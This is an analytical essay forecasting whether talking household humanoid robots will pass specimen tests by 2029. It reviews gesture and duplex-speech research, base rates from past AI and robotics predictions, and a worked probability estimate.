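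People who watched recordings of the physical SocialHumanoid robot rated its naturalness at 4.23 out of 5. The same robot with its speech switched off scored 4.12, so the rating can't have depended much on whether speech and movement fitted together. Viewers also rated how much the delays disturbed them at an average of 3.14 on a five-point scale, which suggests that they noticed the delays.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *Reality Check*. They showed 131 people an animated character whose movements came either from a real speaker or from one of three recent gesture programs. Viewers rated the real speaker's movements higher for human-likeness, likeability and how well they matched the speech. A robot would probably do worse than an animated character because it also has to obey physics.

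None of these studies asked viewers to decide whether a person or a program was in control, which is what Q3 turns on.

### The iCub test

Francesca Ciardo, Agnieszka Wykowska and others at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) did ask that question, though without speech, in a "nonverbal Turing test" published in *Science Robotics* in 2022. Two participants in separate rooms each sat beside an iCub, a small humanoid robot, and shared a task with it in which they pressed buttons in response to images on a screen. Sometimes a program controlled when the robot pressed its button, and sometimes the participant in the other room did. The program's reaction times fell within the human range but were not spread across it as a person's are.

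Participants couldn't tell when the program was in control, which IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour* describes as a pass. But they recognised human control more often than chance would predict.

Under Q3's rule the same result could well be a failure, because the rule counts both the human sessions and the program's. If observers correctly identify 60% of the human sessions and 50% of the program's, they are right 55% of the time overall, which over enough sessions is clearly better than guessing. Whoever runs Q3 therefore has to pool the answers from both kinds of session. Otherwise a robot could pass merely because observers were undecided about it.

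Participants in the iCub study also had only the timing of button presses to judge by. The result is interesting for psychology because people evidently pick up very slight signs of a human presence, but it is poor evidence about a robot that walks and talks. Wykowska wanted to study more complex behaviour and richer interaction next. Nobody seems to have run the full comparison yet, with speech and housework in the same session.

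### Robots that serve the public

Robots that talk and gesture now greet customers in shops, restaurants and reception areas. In November 2026, AGIBOT, one of China's largest robot makers, published a test based on this work, *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The test played 1,507 recorded or computer-generated scenes to five real-time AI services, and none did consistently well. The five included Google's Gemini Live and OpenAI's GPT Realtime, but not the newer GPT-Live.

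In scenes from robots working in public, the services offered help unprompted in only 18% to 34% of the cases where annotators thought somebody needed it. In computer-generated scenes of danger, such as a child climbing a shelf while an adult looked the other way, they spoke up 17% to 49% of the time. They also spoke in 22% to 66% of the scenes in which nobody wanted anything. An observer in Q3 could easily tell such a robot from one run by a hidden operator, who would be unlikely to stay silent while a child climbed a bookcase.

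The services were also poor at detecting whether a speaker was talking to the robot or to somebody else. The best was right 82% of the time, but three of the five were right only about 40% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. This matters a lot in a family kitchen, where most of what people say isn't meant for the robot.

When the researchers filtered noise out of the recordings, three of the five services transcribed the words more accurately, but all five got worse at identifying who had spoken. The filter still helped some services keep track of customers' orders, so it may have been worth using, but nobody could have predicted its net effect by testing the parts separately.

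The test may underrate a service because the people in the recordings couldn't react to what it said, so they couldn't repeat themselves or help it out. It may also overrate how close machines are to talking and moving like people, because it leaves out skilled handling of objects. AGIBOT has planned but not yet run its tests of when a physical robot starts and stops speaking and moving.

### The case that joining is engineering

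The best argument for the optimists is that these teams reused so many existing parts. SocialHumanoid and ECHO-G use the same balance controller (SONIC), the same program for converting human movement, and the same commercially available robot, so the researchers could concentrate on the gestures. VITA-E is also modular, and its developers say it would work with other action models, including one from Physical Intelligence. Teams can often swap in a better part when one appears.

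New combinations can also be trained without collecting much new data. Before its additional training, the model inside VITA-E gave a correct action command at most 10% of the time and never stopped when told to. Afterwards it gave a correct command 95% of the time and stopped 100% of the time. To teach it about interruptions, the researchers inserted "Stop!" at random points in recordings of ordinary tasks and wrote in the correct response, so they didn't have to film people interrupting a robot.

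Other teams build speech and movement into a single model from the start. ELLSA 2, described in *Full-Duplex Interaction with Speech, Expressions and Gestures* (2026), learns to speak, gesture and change its expression together. *Motion-Omni* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that produces a spoken reply along with face, hand and body movements for an on-screen character. It ran 5.4 times faster than a chain that generated speech first and movement afterwards, and came within 2% of that chain on automatic measures of movement.

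But *Motion-Omni* also contains some of the best evidence against simply joining existing parts. In an early trial, the researchers left the speech part unchanged and trained only the movement part, and the movements were visibly out of step with the voice. The problem eased only when they trained the two together. Joint training may not always be necessary, since EMODY Flow did very well on benchmarks with an unchanged speech model. If it usually is, then "joining existing parts" is a misleading description. Every new voice model would need joint training before a robot could use it, so robots would tend to lag behind the best voice systems.

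### How errors compound

A long chain of parts may fail even if each part works well. The exchange about the tea can be split into ten steps: the robot hears the words, recognises that they are meant for it, waits for the speaker to finish, recalls the sugar, says the answer, gestures only with its free hand, holds the cup level, stays upright, remembers where it was going and puts the cup down. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole exchange succeeds only about 60% of the time, as with the ten steps of clearing a table. This calculation, like the figures below, treats the steps as independent.

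| Success at each step | All 10 steps succeed | All 30 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A forecaster who sees ten good components and expects a good robot is overlooking this.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every slip as final. If the robot notices and corrects half its slips, the 60% rises to about 78%. If it corrects four out of five, the figure is 90%. Some slips also matter more than others, so spilling tea is worse than missing a nod, although an observer looking for signs of a program might care about the nod.

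Speech can even make the combined system more reliable. A robot that can ask "which cupboard do these go in?" will avoid some mistakes that a silent one would make, and a householder can warn it before it puts a wool jumper in the dryer. So a talking robot may not be worse at housework than a silent one.

Still, Q3 allows few new mistakes. A robot that only just meets the Q2 standard finishes 90% of its jobs. If talking stops it from finishing one in twenty of the jobs it would otherwise have finished, its completion rate drops to 85.5% and it fails Q3, even if it converses well.

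### Too few examples of people talking while they work

Robots' gesture networks learn from people who are only talking, so they learn how people move their hands when they aren't holding anything. BEAT2 contains 60 hours of people answering everyday questions. Yang and colleagues added four hours of two professional actors performing scripts, to make the emotions easier to recognise.

This is a problem for the robot with the tea. SocialHumanoid bases its gestures on the sound of the reply, an emotion label and its previous movement, and ECHO-G bases them on the sound and the words. Neither uses information about what the robot is holding. On its own, such a program might make the robot say "no, I forgot the sugar" and shrug with both arms while holding the tea.

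Engineers could prevent spills by forbidding the gesture program to use the arm holding the cup, but the result wouldn't match how people move. A person with one hand full nods more, leans, or points with an elbow. A program can only learn this from examples, and few recordings include the speech, the movement and the object in the hand.

Teams can create some of the missing data. Ma and colleagues found no large enough collection of speech and movement, so they used an existing program to generate movements for 1,402 hours of synthetic speech. They accept that this limits the quality, since their model learns to imitate the program rather than people. Cooking videos might be a better source because cooks talk and work at the same time, but they mostly talk to a camera, so they are rarely interrupted.

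I think this shortage is due more to money than to any fundamental obstacle. Companies that already pay people to record themselves doing chores could ask them to chat while they work. Whether they do depends on customer demand, and a family that buys a robot to do the laundry may not care how well it gestures.

### Timing and appearance

A body also makes timing faults easier to notice. A caller who waits two seconds for a voice assistant to answer hears a short silence and may blame the connection, but someone who speaks to a robot with the same delay sees it walk on as though it had heard nothing, then nod, then speak. Speech and movement can also be late by different amounts, and the mismatch is another clue that the robot is a machine. VITA-E's answers and SocialHumanoid's gestures would each be late even if used alone, and a robot that used both would have to delay one to match the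 other.

People may also judge a robot more harshly because it looks like them. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a machine more as it becomes more human-like, but are suddenly repelled when it is almost human. He called this dip in liking the uncanny valley, and thought that movement would deepen it. Du and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which viewers were less tolerant of odd movements in characters with photographic skin than in stylised ones. In their own study, a character with a frozen face seemed less human than the same character with its face blurred or masked.

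Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanoid Factors* that people who meet a human-shaped robot expect it to communicate like a human, whether or not it can, and may become confused or lose trust when it falls short.

An eerie face matters less for Q3 than for a robot meant to pass as a person in the street, because it would be equally eerie in both kinds of session. But a very human-like body would let the hidden operator express more, such as by raising an eyebrow at the right moment, and the program would have to match that. A team that wants to pass Q3 should probably build a plain robot with little or no face and a limited range of gestures. That would be a legitimate pass, though less impressive than headlines would make it sound.

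### A working combination is not yet a product

Q3 requires a robot that works in 30 homes, but the robot need not be on sale. A research team can send an engineer to each home, repair the robot overnight and ignore the cost. VITA-E runs two copies of its model, so it needs more computing power than a single model would. SocialHumanoid's timings come from a powerful desktop graphics card and exclude the language model and the speech synthesiser. These limitations would not prevent a team from running the test, but a company would have to fit everything into a machine that a family can afford, and make it stop every time somebody says "stop". A research team could therefore combine the parts successfully years before a company sells such a robot.

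A company could also sell a talking household robot before it has one that can pass anything like Q3, particularly if remote operators take over the difficult chores, as 1X planned for NEO. Such a launch would be weak evidence for Q3, just as NEO's sales are weak evidence for Q2. Many customers would still reasonably say that the prediction had come true, because their robot would both talk and do the dishes.

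## What past predictions show

Past predictions are a useful check on the evidence about the machines themselves, because a forecaster can count how often similar claims came true without first deciding how good the latest robot is. But the result depends heavily on which predictions the forecaster treats as similar.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what the site calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By early September 2026 it had settled five of them, and only one had come true. Seven weeks later, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everybody had expected too little. Both findings can be right, because predictions get called loud when they are startling, and a list of startling predictions will contain many that went too far. Many of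 Todd's forecasts came from panels that answered the same questions whether or not their answers were startling.

### From a list to a base rate

The counting itself is simple:

1. Choose the reference class before looking at how the predictions turned out.
2. Keep only those whose dates have passed. If a prediction for 2035 has already come true, leave it out for now, since the other predictions for 2035 have not yet had the chance to fail.
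3. Judge each one by its original wording.
4. Divide the number that came true by the total.

Base rates from small classes need a correction. If none of three predictions came true, the raw base rate is zero, but a fourth could still come true. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the successes and two to the total, which gives 1 in 5, or 20%. For the Ledger's one success in five, it gives 2 in 7, or 29%.

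The rule assumes that the cases are independent, like coin tosses. Predictions about AI often aren't, because one event can settle many of them at once.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

The best-known collection of AI predictions is in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The paper uses an earlier literature search by two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, who found 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI with roughly human mental abilities.

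The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year that a predictor gave a 50% chance. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about machines slightly below human level or far above it. He also had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date, which could move a prediction by fifteen years.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But about a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to attract funding but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might still save them. They found little support for it, as only 12 of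 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and these clustered in much the same way. Laplace's rule gives a base rate of about 6% for no successes in fifteen. However, all fifteen predicted the same event, the arrival of human-level AI. When it had not arrived by 1990, every prediction of an earlier date failed together, so the fifteen failures are much weaker evidence than fifteen independent ones. If it arrives in some future year, many predictions will come true together, and the record will look much better.

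### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, noticed that their published data did not show who was an expert.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a misread column. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and one entry was "expert authority". This seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who gave an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. Five people, including Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks, appeared in both groups, which made the groups look alike. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

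Armstrong then redid the comparison with proper groups. "AGI researchers" are people working on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

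So the groups do differ, although some contain only a few people. Every group except "others" still favors dates a couple of decades away. The correction removes the evidence that experts are no better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate, because the event they were predicting had not happened. The 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the original claim, so readers may still come across it.

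AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the same collection, with 65 predictions left after removing duplicates and repeated predictions by one person within ten years. People who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, presumably because people who expect little to happen rarely write articles about it. A forecaster who builds a reference class from press articles will therefore start with an optimistic sample, and probably a low success rate.

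This collection is a rather distant reference class for the three specimen questions. Most of the predictors were forecasting a machine with all human mental abilities, decades ahead, while the questions are about particular tests within three years.

### How often AI was over-promised

Muehlhauser (2016) found one clear period of excitement about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. He read histories of the field and tracked down the original predictions for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He was checking the common belief that AI goes through regular cycles of hype and disappointment, which would be a reason to trust today's optimism less. The second wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. His collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between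 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from computer power.

Some early forecasts were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing their own successors by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years.

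Some famous predictions look worse when quoted than they did in the original. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, and critics have quoted it ever since. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs that involved rough, irregular surroundings or dealing with others face to face. That was a fairly good forecast for robots in kitchens. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as promising a machine within three to eight years that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky denied having said it, and the article made other mistakes, including getting Alan Turing's first name wrong.

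A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field believed. About 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later still. The 50 years ended in 2022, so nearly 60% of the predictions were too early, though most respondents had expected it to take more than 20 years.

Muehlhauser's review weakens the argument from repeated failure, because one long disappointment is much weaker evidence than five. It gives optimists about robots only limited support, because the expert systems of the 1980s did useful work in companies but still fell short of their promoters' promises, and today's humanoids are also commercial products with promoters. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from early AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012, so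 a different search might have found quite different dates.

### Surveys with dated milestones

Surveys avoid much of this selection, since the organisers choose the questions and put them to people who might never have made a prediction otherwise. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They asked about 32 milestones, including several that involve speech or robots. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the questions with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

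The table gives the dates by which the median respondent saw an even chance of reaching each milestone. The dates come from the blogger Scott Alexander's article *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. The milestones follow the surveys' wording, which is sometimes more lenient than his labels. For example, he describes robots folding laundry "as well as the best humans", but the surveys asked only about matching the median employee of a clothing store.

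| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2023 | 2025 | Met by 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2026 | 2027 | Alexander counts it as met in 2022 in one list, but not in another |
| Read a passage aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | No clear test |
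| Handle telephone banking as well as human staff | 2022 | 2027 | Missed the first date; no clear test since |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Missed the first date; probably still not met |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | Feasible by April 2026 |

The forecast dates in the 2023 survey were one year earlier on average than those in the 2022 survey. The 2023 forecasts still put the chance of machines being able to fold laundry within ten years at 50% or higher.

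Robots have narrowly missed the laundry milestone. Sunday Robotics reported folding clothes correctly 99.1% of the time, which may well match a shop assistant for reliability. But the milestone also requires speed, and Figure allowed its robots three minutes for each towel, which would be too slow for a shop assistant.

The experts' date for the essay depends on how their answers are combined. Alexander uses a median and is impressed that the experts of 2016 chose 2023, which was exactly right. Grace and colleagues give 2026 for the same survey, because they fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year at which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment. The choice of method can therefore move the date by about three years,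 so a miss of a year or two in the table means little.

### Does the Beijing race settle the running item?

Lightning, a two-legged robot running without remote control, won the 2026 half-marathon in 50:26. It averaged just under twelve minutes per 5 km, a distance that takes the best human runners more than twelve and a half minutes.

Strictly speaking, the robot didn't beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race. It ran a different distance, and it beat a record time in a race the record holder wasn't running. If the item asked whether such a 5 km race had taken place, the answer would still be no.

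But the surveys asked when each milestone would be *feasible*. Grace and colleagues count a milestone as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to, and they tell respondents to ignore whether any lab would. The race shows that the milestone is feasible under that definition, because a company whose robot can run 21 km at that pace could certainly enter it for 5 km on a city street.

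The definition also makes the date of feasibility earlier. If a company could do something in April 2026 after less than a year's work, it was already feasible in 2025. Yet the robots that raced in spring 2025 did not look competitive. People can't see that something is feasible in this sense until somebody makes the effort, so judges tend to date it late.

The experts of 2016 were therefore about right. The experts of 2022 had six more years of evidence but did much worse, predicting the milestone for 2032. They presumably extrapolated from how often robots had walked poorly and fallen during those six years.

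### Alexander's criticism of the surveys

The same thing happened with many other milestones, which is Alexander's main complaint. The 2016 survey looked excellent when he graded it in 2023, with as many milestones arriving early as late. But the 2022 survey did badly. By his count, nine milestones had arrived earlier than its respondents expected and none later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

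Machines had already reached some of the milestones when the survey went out. A program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the experts surveyed in 2022 expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. The question may have misled them, since few people expect a survey to ask about something that has already happened. But ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

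Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, whatever the current year. If they did only this, every predicted date would have moved six years later between the two surveys, whereas none would have moved if they had firm dates in mind and learned nothing new. The median shift was three years, halfway between these two cases. The dates for laundry and the 5 km race moved by five and a half and six years respectively, so the experts seem to have relied almost entirely on a number of years that sounded right for the robot items.

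Wording also matters a great deal. In 2016 the respondents gave 2061 as the date when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 as the date when machines could do every *occupation*. In all three surveys, people also gave later dates when asked how likely something was by a fixed year than when asked which year had a given probability. In 2023 they put an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task 34 years away when given fixed years, and 17 years away when given probabilities. Q1, Q2 and Q3 all fix the year, so anyone who answers them directly may lean towards lower probabilities. It helps to also ask which year has an even chance and check whether the two answers agree.

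Even the 2022 respondents had a slight idea of which tasks machines would master first. The correlation between their predicted order and the real one was 0.1 to 0.2. Alexander doesn't conclude that the surveys are worthless, and he thinks people who dismiss such forecasts usually replace them with a guess that favors the view they already preferred.

### What companies promised

Companies that build robots and self-driving cars have a different record. The table lists some of the best-known promises that came with dates, including those that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has made about the company's humanoid robot, Optimus.

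| Promise | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel | August 2016 | 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in October 2022 |
| General Motors: robotaxis at scale in big cities | November 2017 | 2019 | Its Cruise unit opened driverless rides to the public in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Tesla: over a million robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | 2020 | A small service began in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
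| Tesla: a humanoid prototype | August 2021 | 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| Tesla: Optimus in production | April 2022 | 2023 | Musk still described it as in research and development in January 2026 |
| Tesla: Optimus doing useful work in Tesla's own factories | July 2024 | 2025 | Musk said in January 2026 that the factories were not using it in any material way |

Of the six predictions, only the prototype arrived on time. It was also the easiest to deliver, because a prototype has to work only once, on a stage, with its makers there to help. The other five required machines that worked day after day among people busy with other things.

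A technology can miss its predicted date and still arrive later. Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, so the sceptics who said cars would never drive themselves were also wrong. But if a question has a deadline, a machine that arrives two years late still counts as a NO.

These promises are also a poor sample, since people remember them because they went wrong. Those who made them had reasons to be optimistic that had little to do with accuracy. A chief executive who names an ambitious date can attract investors and engineers, and may make the staff work faster.

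### Forecasts that expected too little

Todd's scoring covers the same years, with the opposite result. In August 2025 he joined a panel whose members predicted AI's scores on various tests. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most of the others expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

He expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, again more than most forecasters did. AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and it reached that level by April.

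The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on political and economic questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. According to Todd, when they promised something in six months, anyone who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done well.

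Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step. In his view, it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% because both double the score, so low scores can hide rapid progress.

This record also calls for some caution, because the forecasts cover a single stretch of unusually fast progress. If the overall trend is faster than expected, results exceed the forecasts on every test at the same time. Todd also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and it has.

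### A sceptic who was wrong about robots

Some pessimistic forecasts about humanoid robots have also been wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find customers who needed them. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Figure alone raised over $1 billion, at fifteen times its valuation nineteen months earlier.

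State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* grades this as a miss and explains it sensibly. The reviewers had assumed that investors would wait for evidence of paying customers, but investors put money in on the chance that general-purpose robots would become a huge market. The doubts about customers may still prove right. The review now recommends that any robotics forecast specify whether it is about the machines' abilities, continued use by customers, profits, or funding.

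For Q2, the money mostly affects how many companies will still be trying in 2029. More attempts make a success more likely, but self-driving cars also attracted billions before most of the companies developing them gave up.

### Why talk and movement seem to teach opposite lessons

There is some truth in the idea that forecasts predict progress that is too slow for language and too fast for robots. Robot companies lack a ready-made supply of training data and have to build and repair every machine, whereas a developer can copy a finished language model at almost no cost.

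But the two records also differ in who made the forecasts and what they were about. Todd's panel had nothing to sell and mostly predicted the best score that any AI would reach on a test, while Tesla and Ford predicted working products and had a lot to sell. So the comparison can't show whether the records differ because one is about language and the other about robots, or because of these other differences.

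The difference between a demonstration and a dependable service seems to explain at least as much about how forecasts turned out as the difference between talking and moving. The 5 km race is a robot milestone, but it tests only whether the best machine can do something, and experts in 2022 expected it six years later than it happened. The Ledger's failed predictions are about software, but they include predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Both required people to change their habits, and both failed, as the promises about robotaxis did.

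Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that only takes enough money and work, from "insight", progress that needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind but very bad at predicting insight. Running turned out to be grind once engineers could train robots to balance in simulation. If Brooks is right about touch, skilled hands may still need an insight, though making beds probably doesn't.

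On this view, Q1 belongs with the benchmarks, because one good study can settle it. Q2 falls between benchmarks and services. Nobody has to sell the robot, but it has to succeed nine times out of ten in strangers' homes, which is much closer to providing a service than running a sprint is.

### How memory distorts the count

Suppose people made 100 predictions about robots and 40 came true. A sceptic remembers four out of five of the failures but only one in five of the successes. The sceptic correctly recalls 48 failures and 8 successes, and so believes that 14% of such predictions come true. An enthusiast with the opposite habit correctly recalls 32 successes and 12 failures, and puts the figure at 73%.

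People often remember failed forecasts and forget successful ones. Failures make better stories, especially when the forecaster was rich and very confident. Successes soon seem obvious, and hardly anyone now remembers that a computer writing a decent history essay was once a forecast.

The remedy is to use lists drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as the survey milestones, and to count every item. When no such list exists, a forecaster can at least build one reference class from sources that favour the technology and another from sources that mock it. If the two base rates are far apart, the range between them is a fairer summary than either rate.

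### Ranges for the three questions

The table applies this to the specimen questions. All the percentages are illustrative and come from Laplace's rule. Where a class covers more than the three years left before the deadline, its percentage is converted to three years, assuming the chance of success was the same every year.

| Question | Reference class | Successes | Illustrative base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
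| Q1 | Ten speech and language milestones in the 2016 survey, graded in 2023 | 5 of 10 | 26% |
| Q1 | Todd's three test-score and task-length forecasts for the end of 2026 | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Q2 | Survey milestones that need skilled hands (laundry, Lego), 2016–2026 | 0 of 2 | 8% |
| Q2 | The six company promises above | 1 of 6 | 25% |
| Q3 | Predictions of human-level AI that were due by 2012 | 0 of 15 | 1% |

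For **Q1**, a usable range is 25% to 80%. The lower figure is probably too low, because Alexander stopped grading in 2023 and AI has improved a lot since. The upper figure comes from three forecasts that all benefited from the same fast trend, and it applies only to marks that forecasters already expect AI to reach by the date. That condition seems to hold here, since the Metaculus crowd gave AI an 85% chance of passing the much longer Kapor–Kurzweil test. Neither figure accounts for the chance that nobody runs the study.

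For **Q2**, the range is 8% to 25%. The lower figure treats laundry as still unmet and assumes that no robot can yet build any Lego set from its instructions, which was the surveys' other test of dexterity. Adding the 5 km race to this class makes one success in three and raises the figure from 8% to 14%. The class is too small to rely on much, since a single race changes the figure this much even though running is little evidence about washing dishes. The company promises give a higher figure only because of the Optimus prototype.

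For **Q3**, a range of 1% to 12% seems fair. The lower figure is three years' share of the 6% from the fifteen failed predictions, spread over twenty years, which is roughly how far ahead such predictions tended to look. That is a low estimate for Q3, which requires much less than human-level AI. The upper figure is half the upper figure for Q2, based on a guess that at most half of the robots good enough for Q2 would also pass for a person at the controls. There is no better class of past predictions to use, because hardly anyone has made a dated, checkable prediction about a machine that holds a conversation while doing housework.

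## From evidence to a probability

The base rates leave a wide range for each question, so a forecaster still has to choose a number. An imaginary Forecaster A, working in December 2026, gives Q1 an 80% chance, Q2 40% and Q3 20%. All of A's probabilities are illustrative. Each step shows whether a number comes from a source or from A's judgment, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

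### Base rates first

Forecasters often call the base rate the "outside view" and the details of the particular case the "inside view". Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) gives the example of guessing whether the Renzetti family owns a pet. A good forecaster first looks up what share of American households have pets (about 62%), then adjusts for what they know about the Renzettis.

The main evidence for working in this order comes from the Good Judgment Project, a volunteer team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Trained volunteers noted which of the project's principles they had used for each forecast. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. This is a correlation, and careful people may both use comparison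 classes and forecast well. But the project also ran an experiment, reported in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), in which less than an hour of training on base rates and other topics improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) later compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones and found no significant gain, though a sample of that size could easily miss a small one.

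Most of the tournament's questions were about geopolitical events less than a year away, so nobody has shown that the method works as well for forecasting robots three years ahead. The method still seems the best place to start.

Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, suggests moving far from the base rate only if conditions have changed dramatically. His example is inflation, which had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the last 30. Forecasters who relied on either figure underestimated the surge that followed the pandemic. Robotics has arguably changed that much too. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that every leading company working on the hardest tasks now starts from a broadly trained model instead of training a new one for each task. Companies made most of the broken promises about robots and self-driving cars before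 this change, so A has some reason to expect better.

### Forecaster A's figures for Q1 and Q2

Odds make it easy to combine evidence. A 20% chance equals odds of 1 to 4. If a piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up in futures where the event happens as in futures where it doesn't, the odds double.

| Step | Q1 | Q2 | Sourced or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of base rates | 25–80% | 8–25% | Calculated from sourced counts; choice of classes is judgment |
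| Starting point | 67% | 20% | Judgment |
| Current level and trend | odds × 5, giving 91% | odds × 6, giving 60% | Evidence sourced, multiplier judgment |
| Known obstacles | odds × 0.8, giving 89% | odds × ⅔, giving 50% | Evidence sourced, multiplier judgment |
| Somebody runs the test in time | × 0.9, giving 80% | × 0.8, giving 40% | Judgment |

For Q1, A starts in the upper half of the base-rate range because the lower figure comes from milestones that Alexander graded in 2023. A raises the odds because language models already pass typed tests both shorter and longer than ten minutes, and voice systems have recently become much better at timing. A then lowers them a little because companies don't want their products to pass for people, and judges are getting used to synthetic voices. The top of the range comes from forecasts that all benefited from rapid AI progress, so A can't give that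 progress full weight again.

For Q2, A starts near the top of the range because nobody has to sell the robot. The large multiplier comes mostly from Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes. There is also some evidence that Figure's models are improving. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much training data for the chores, did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as the previous model had done in a single place where it had trained. Figure released the two models about eight months apart. It has committed $3.5 billion worth of computing to training Helix, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

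The main obstacle is that Q2's organiser draws the chores at random. Rivière and Denain found that, of six household tasks, robots had shown reasonable reliability in new homes on only two, folding laundry and tidying. Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, cooking and taking out the rubbish were further off. Those findings date from February, but Figure's test covered only tidying, towels and beds, so it provides little evidence about the other four tasks. If the organiser drew equally from the six tasks and a robot succeeded at the two easier ones 99% of the time, it would still have to average 85.5% on the rest to reach 90% overall.

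The multiplier of six is probably the most debatable number in the table. With a multiplier of three, A would be at 27% for Q2.

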